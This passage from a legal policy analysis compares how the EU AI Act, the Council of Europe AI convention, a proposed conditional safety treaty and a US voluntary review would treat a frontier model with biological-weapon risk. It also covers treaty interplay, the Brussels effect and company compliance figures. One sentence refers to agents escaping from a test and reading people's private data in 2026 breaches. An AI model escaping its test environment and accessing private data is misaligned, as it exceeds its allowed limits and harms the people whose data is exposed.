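Other critics think the Act already requires too much. Kroet (2025), in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, reported that in November 2025 Virkkunen announced "targeted amendments" likely to ease the burden on AI companies. The preamble to the resulting amendment acknowledges that the burden had been "heavier than expected". This mainly refers to high-risk systems, whose providers were preparing for rules before the standards were finished. The amendment did not change Articles 51 to 55, so frontier developers have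 the same basic duties as before.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that academic researchers routinely publish models and code alongside their papers, and that doing so could put them under the same obligations as Meta or Google without the time, money or expertise to meet them. This is a fair criticism of the Act as a whole, but it applies little to the duties for frontier models. Hardly any university can afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and researchers who publish smaller models under a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation.

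Large developers already do much of what the Act requires, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The Act and the Code add outside evaluators, regular updates and answering officials' questions, but they don't impose a waiting period. Meta's objection is more serious, because a company that cannot tell what "adequate" means may spend heavily and still face a fine. The Commission could address this objection by publishing examples of evidence it has accepted and rejected, with trade secrets removed.

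The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the EU's law on competition in digital markets. Fining OpenAI or Anthropic could bring another such threat, and a threat to European carmakers or farmers might influence the Commission more than anything in a model report.

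## How the EU AI Act compares with the treaties

The EU can already require an American company to explain how it tested a frontier model. No treaty can do this yet, because the Council of Europe's convention is not in force and the stricter treaties are only proposals. The American government's own review is voluntary. The AI Act may therefore have to partly substitute for a treaty.

### One model under four sets of rules

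Suppose an American company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and plans to offer it worldwide through an app. A week before launch, its tests suggest that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The safeguards stop most attempts to get such help, but not all. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Assume that the convention is in force, that the United States has joined the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, and that the treaty's threshold covers this model.

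In a country that had ratified the convention and chosen to apply its chapters to companies, the company would have to run whatever tests that country's law required. According to the convention's official commentary, testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system, so the country could have an auditor check the biology results, but it wouldn't have to. After the bad result, the government would need measures that seek to ensure harm is "adequately addressed", and it would have to consider whether to ban certain uses. It could meet both obligations without postponing the launch.

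The conditional treaty would probably give the earliest warning, because safety institutes would have been testing the model during development. If they determined that the risk was unacceptable, the American government would have to make the company pause. But the proposal does not clearly cover mixed evidence, such as safeguards that usually work, so whether the company had to wait would depend on the treaty's final wording.

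The AI Act requires the company to assess the biological risk, and by signing the Code the company has promised to release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. If it decides its safeguards are good enough, it can launch on schedule. Officials could block the launch only if they had initial evidence that the company had broken the Act, and a company that tested thoroughly but interpreted the results generously might not have broken it.

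In the United States, officials might never consider the biology result, because the voluntary review covers only models that are exceptionally good at hacking, and this one may not be. If it is, the company can choose to give security agencies access to it for up to 30 days, but the agencies could not stop the launch whatever they found.

| Rules | What the company must test | Who sees the results | Must release wait? | After a bad result | Step on the scale |
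|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Whatever national law considers appropriate | Whoever national law names, if anyone | Only until the required tests are done | The government must address the harm in a way it chooses | Testing duty |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The model, with audits of security and governance | Auditors and safety institutes | Yes, if the institutes must first be convinced | The company's government makes it pause | Demonstration duty or approval requirement, depending on the final wording |
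| EU AI Act, with the Code | Systemic risks, including biological weapons | The AI Office, by the day of release | No, except under an urgent order | The Commission can seek safeguards, restrictions or a recall, and can impose fines | Notification duty and a weak demonstration duty |
| US voluntary review | Nothing | Security agencies, if the company agrees | No | Officials can warn and prepare defenders | None, though a company may volunteer a demonstration |

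The measures also differ in where they apply. If the Commission had the model withdrawn, people in the EU would lose it, but people in Brazil or the United States could still use it. A pause under the conditional treaty would affect every market, because the company's own government would impose it. The treaty therefore has the better remedy for dangers that cross borders, such as someone outside the EU using the model to prepare an attack inside it.

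### How the Act and the convention fit together

Negotiators agreed on Article 27(2) of the convention to avoid giving EU countries two sets of rules for the same systems. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) reprints the clause with the official commentary. EU members that are parties to the convention apply EU rules to one another in the matters it covers. They must still respect the convention's object and purpose, and it applies in full between them and other parties. If France, Germany and Japan all joined, the AI Act would govern a dispute between France and Germany about an untested recruitment program, while the convention would govern a similar dispute between France and Japan.

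The clause currently applies to no EU country. The Dutch Treaty Database lists no EU country as a signatory, because the EU joined the convention in their place. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which the member states' ministers adopted in April, makes the EU the sole party on behalf of all 27 countries. It gives the legal reasons: the convention and the AI Act overlap so much that joining the convention could affect the EU's common rules, and in such cases EU law lets only the EU conclude a treaty.

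Article 27(2) also covers other countries to the extent that EU rules bind them. According to the commentary, this is meant for countries that take part in the EU's internal market. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein do so through the European Economic Area and have all signed the convention, so they may be the first countries to use the clause.

The decision also commits the EU to carrying out the convention "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The convention therefore adds no new testing duty for companies selling in the EU. The Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so the EU has a good claim to meet the convention's testing clause for those models.

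The EU's claim is weaker for high-risk systems. If the convention took effect on 1 April 2027, the earliest realistic date, the Act's requirements for recruitment programs and similar systems would not apply for another eight months. Until then, the EU could cite its data protection and discrimination laws, which the decision also mentions. It could also argue that "where appropriate" lets it decide when testing begins. Both arguments are reasonable, but a government with weaker laws could use them too.

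The convention might also affect how courts read the Act. EU courts interpret EU laws, as far as possible, in line with treaties that the EU has joined. The convention's research exclusion does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights. A lawyer for the Commission could therefore argue that the Act's own exemption does not protect a company whose agents escape from a test and read people's private data. A lawyer for the company could reply that the EU promised to apply the convention's chapters only to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, which leaves out developing and testing them. The convention therefore strengthens the Commission's case in the dispute over the 2026 breaches somewhat, but probably not enough to win it.

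The EU also wants considerable influence over how other countries interpret the convention, and will seek 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If every current signatory ratified and the other signatories had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes. Where a majority was enough, it could decide what the conference recommended about when testing is "appropriate". Those recommendations would not be binding, though according to the commentary, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith.

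The other parties can refuse, because the conference must adopt its voting rules by consensus. In that case, the decision requires the Commission to propose that the member states join the convention alongside the EU. If they joined, Article 27(2) would apply to EU members for the first time. Either way, the decision bars the Commission from taking positions on national security in the conference, so it could hardly use those meetings to discuss a review like the American one, which security agencies run.

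### What the convention adds outside the EU

The convention would make the most difference in countries that have no AI law. For example, Armenia's government, which has signed the convention but not ratified it, might buy an American model to help decide who receives welfare benefits. The AI Act would not normally cover this, because the government would be using the model in Armenia, on people there. If Armenia ratified the convention, it would have to require testing of the system where appropriate, give people a way to challenge decisions and have an independent body oversee compliance.

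People in the Council of Europe's 46 member states can also complain to the European Court of Human Rights once they have exhausted the remedies at home. The court rules on a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, but often draws on other agreements to interpret it. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the AI convention's principles could therefore guide the development of human rights standards. She also argues that the AI convention's duties are not necessarily weaker because it lacks the Act's risk categories, since states must keep AI consistent with human rights law whatever a system's category.

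Her argument works well for the welfare system, where an identifiable person can show a court what went wrong. It helps less with a frontier model before release, because nobody has yet suffered harm and a judge would struggle to say which tests the right to life required. Japan, Canada and Uruguay are also outside the court's jurisdiction, so people there would depend on their own courts.

The AI convention could reach well beyond Europe. Once it is in force, the Council of Europe can invite countries that did not help negotiate it to join, provided every party agrees. The Council's cybercrime convention had 76 parties by early 2025, at least 30 of them from outside the Council's 46 members. Rotenberg, who took part in drafting the AI convention, expects the United States to have a large influence on whether other non-members join, as it did with the cybercrime convention. So far, five of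 the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the AI convention have signed it, including the United States, and none has ratified it.

### Selling a product and keeping a promise between states

The Act and the convention deal with similar risks but come from different branches of law. The AI Act borrows from EU product-safety law, under which manufacturers must meet set requirements before selling products such as toys or lifts. As Stoyanova points out, the convention is not a product-safety regime. It regulates private companies only indirectly, through the states that join.

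The EU can regulate foreign companies through product law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is established. A developer in San Francisco that wants customers in Madrid has to comply, even though the US government never agreed to the Act. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), people can also rely directly on an EU regulation in member states' ordinary courts. A court might still find that the duty to evaluate a model is owed to public authorities and gives individual users no claim.

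The Commission's leverage over a company depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe. It has little over a developer that earns nothing there and publishes its weights on a foreign server. It also cannot order a halt to training in California the way the American government could. A treaty works through that government, which can send inspectors to a data centre and enforce their decisions. But a treaty doesn't help other countries in this way if the government refuses to join, or if it leaves. A state can withdraw from the Council of Europe's convention by giving notice, and its obligations end three to four months later.

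The two branches of law also treat a model differently before it is sold. Product law centres on the sale, so lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers prototypes and tests. The convention covers a system from planning to retirement, with exclusions for research, defence and national security. A treaty could therefore regulate training and internal use without stretching the idea of a product. Future treaties would do better to concentrate on those stages, since the EU has shown that a large market can regulate sales without a treaty.

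### Whether the Act works as a worldwide standard

EU rules sometimes spread without a treaty, which lawyers call the *Brussels effect*. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use the phrase loosely and distinguishes four versions of it. In one, a law applies abroad by its own terms, as the AI Act does. This differs from a foreign parliament copying the Act or a company following it where it doesn't have to.

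EU policymakers intended the Act as a blueprint for the world, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, but few countries have used it as one. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the American think tank CEPA, names Canada and Brazil as the large economies that came closest to the EU's risk-based model. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in late 2024, but industry got some of its rules on high-risk systems weakened before it went to the lower house. South Korea passed a general AI law that took effect in January 2026, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000).

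Other governments have moved away from the EU's approach. Australia dropped its plan for compulsory conformity assessments, and the American states that regulate frontier models use the training-compute threshold from President Biden's order instead of the EU's lower one. Those states do require safety frameworks similar to those in the EU's Code, but the similarity could be due to the Seoul commitments.

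*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* offers a more favourable way to judge the Act. It finds that the Act mostly sets procedures and leaves much of their content open, so other regulators can learn from it and adapt it without copying its wording. This kind of influence is hard to distinguish from regulators reaching similar answers independently. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that a law deserves imitation only if it covers the most serious risks well, and finds the Act's coverage of deliberate misuse uneven.

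Very heavy demands under the Act might lead companies to keep their models out of Europe. Some have released models there late or not at all, but the AI Act does not seem to be the main reason. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports that Governance AI found 11% of advanced language model releases were delayed or blocked in Europe compared with the United States, and blamed data protection rules. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal models (which process images as well as text). The Act's duties for general-purpose models began four months later, though Meta already knew they were coming.

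These cases date from before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, so companies may be more cautious now. So far, there is little evidence that a duty to test and report, without a waiting period, will drive frontier developers out of a large market. We can't tell from these cases what an approval requirement would do.

The best evidence of the Act's influence concerns companies' own policies. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies around the world. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, mentioned the Act in their governance disclosures. Of these, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU, which is about 96 companies, or roughly 3% of all those analysed. About 34 of the 96 (35%) were American.

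A company based outside the EU must still follow the Act if it sells AI systems there. The figures therefore don't support Hajdari's description of nearly half of the companies that cite the Act as having no legal obligation to follow it. American technology and healthcare companies with a significant EU presence accounted for much of the interest from North America. Many of the 96 companies were probably preparing to obey a law that applied to them, so the figures are better evidence of the Act's legal reach than of how widely companies imitate it. Mentioning a law is also much easier than following it, and only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

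Contracts can require companies to follow the Act even where the law does not apply to them. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) examines banks, technology companies and other regulated organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. It finds that a company may face the Act's requirements because the law applies to it, a customer's contract demands compliance, it needs evidence of good practice to win EU business, or its own regulator asks questions. For example, a Kenyan company that supplies credit-scoring software to a German bank might have to document its tests because the bank insists on it. The study advises companies not to wait for such a demand. The Act's influence in these four countries mainly concerns high-risk uses, since no leading frontier developer is based there.

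The Act affects frontier models abroad mostly because developers usually train one model for every market. If a developer tests that model more thoroughly to satisfy the AI Office, users in Kenya benefit as well. It is hard to say how much the Act adds, because the leading companies already tested their models before it applied. Information about the model spreads less easily than the model itself, because the company sends its report to the AI Office and a Kenyan official has no right to see it.

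The convention could help a little here, because it encourages parties to include countries that have not joined when they exchange information. The EU could use those exchanges to share some of what it learns from developers' reports under the Act, as long as it protected the developers' trade secrets. Other governments would probably get this evidence after the model's release.
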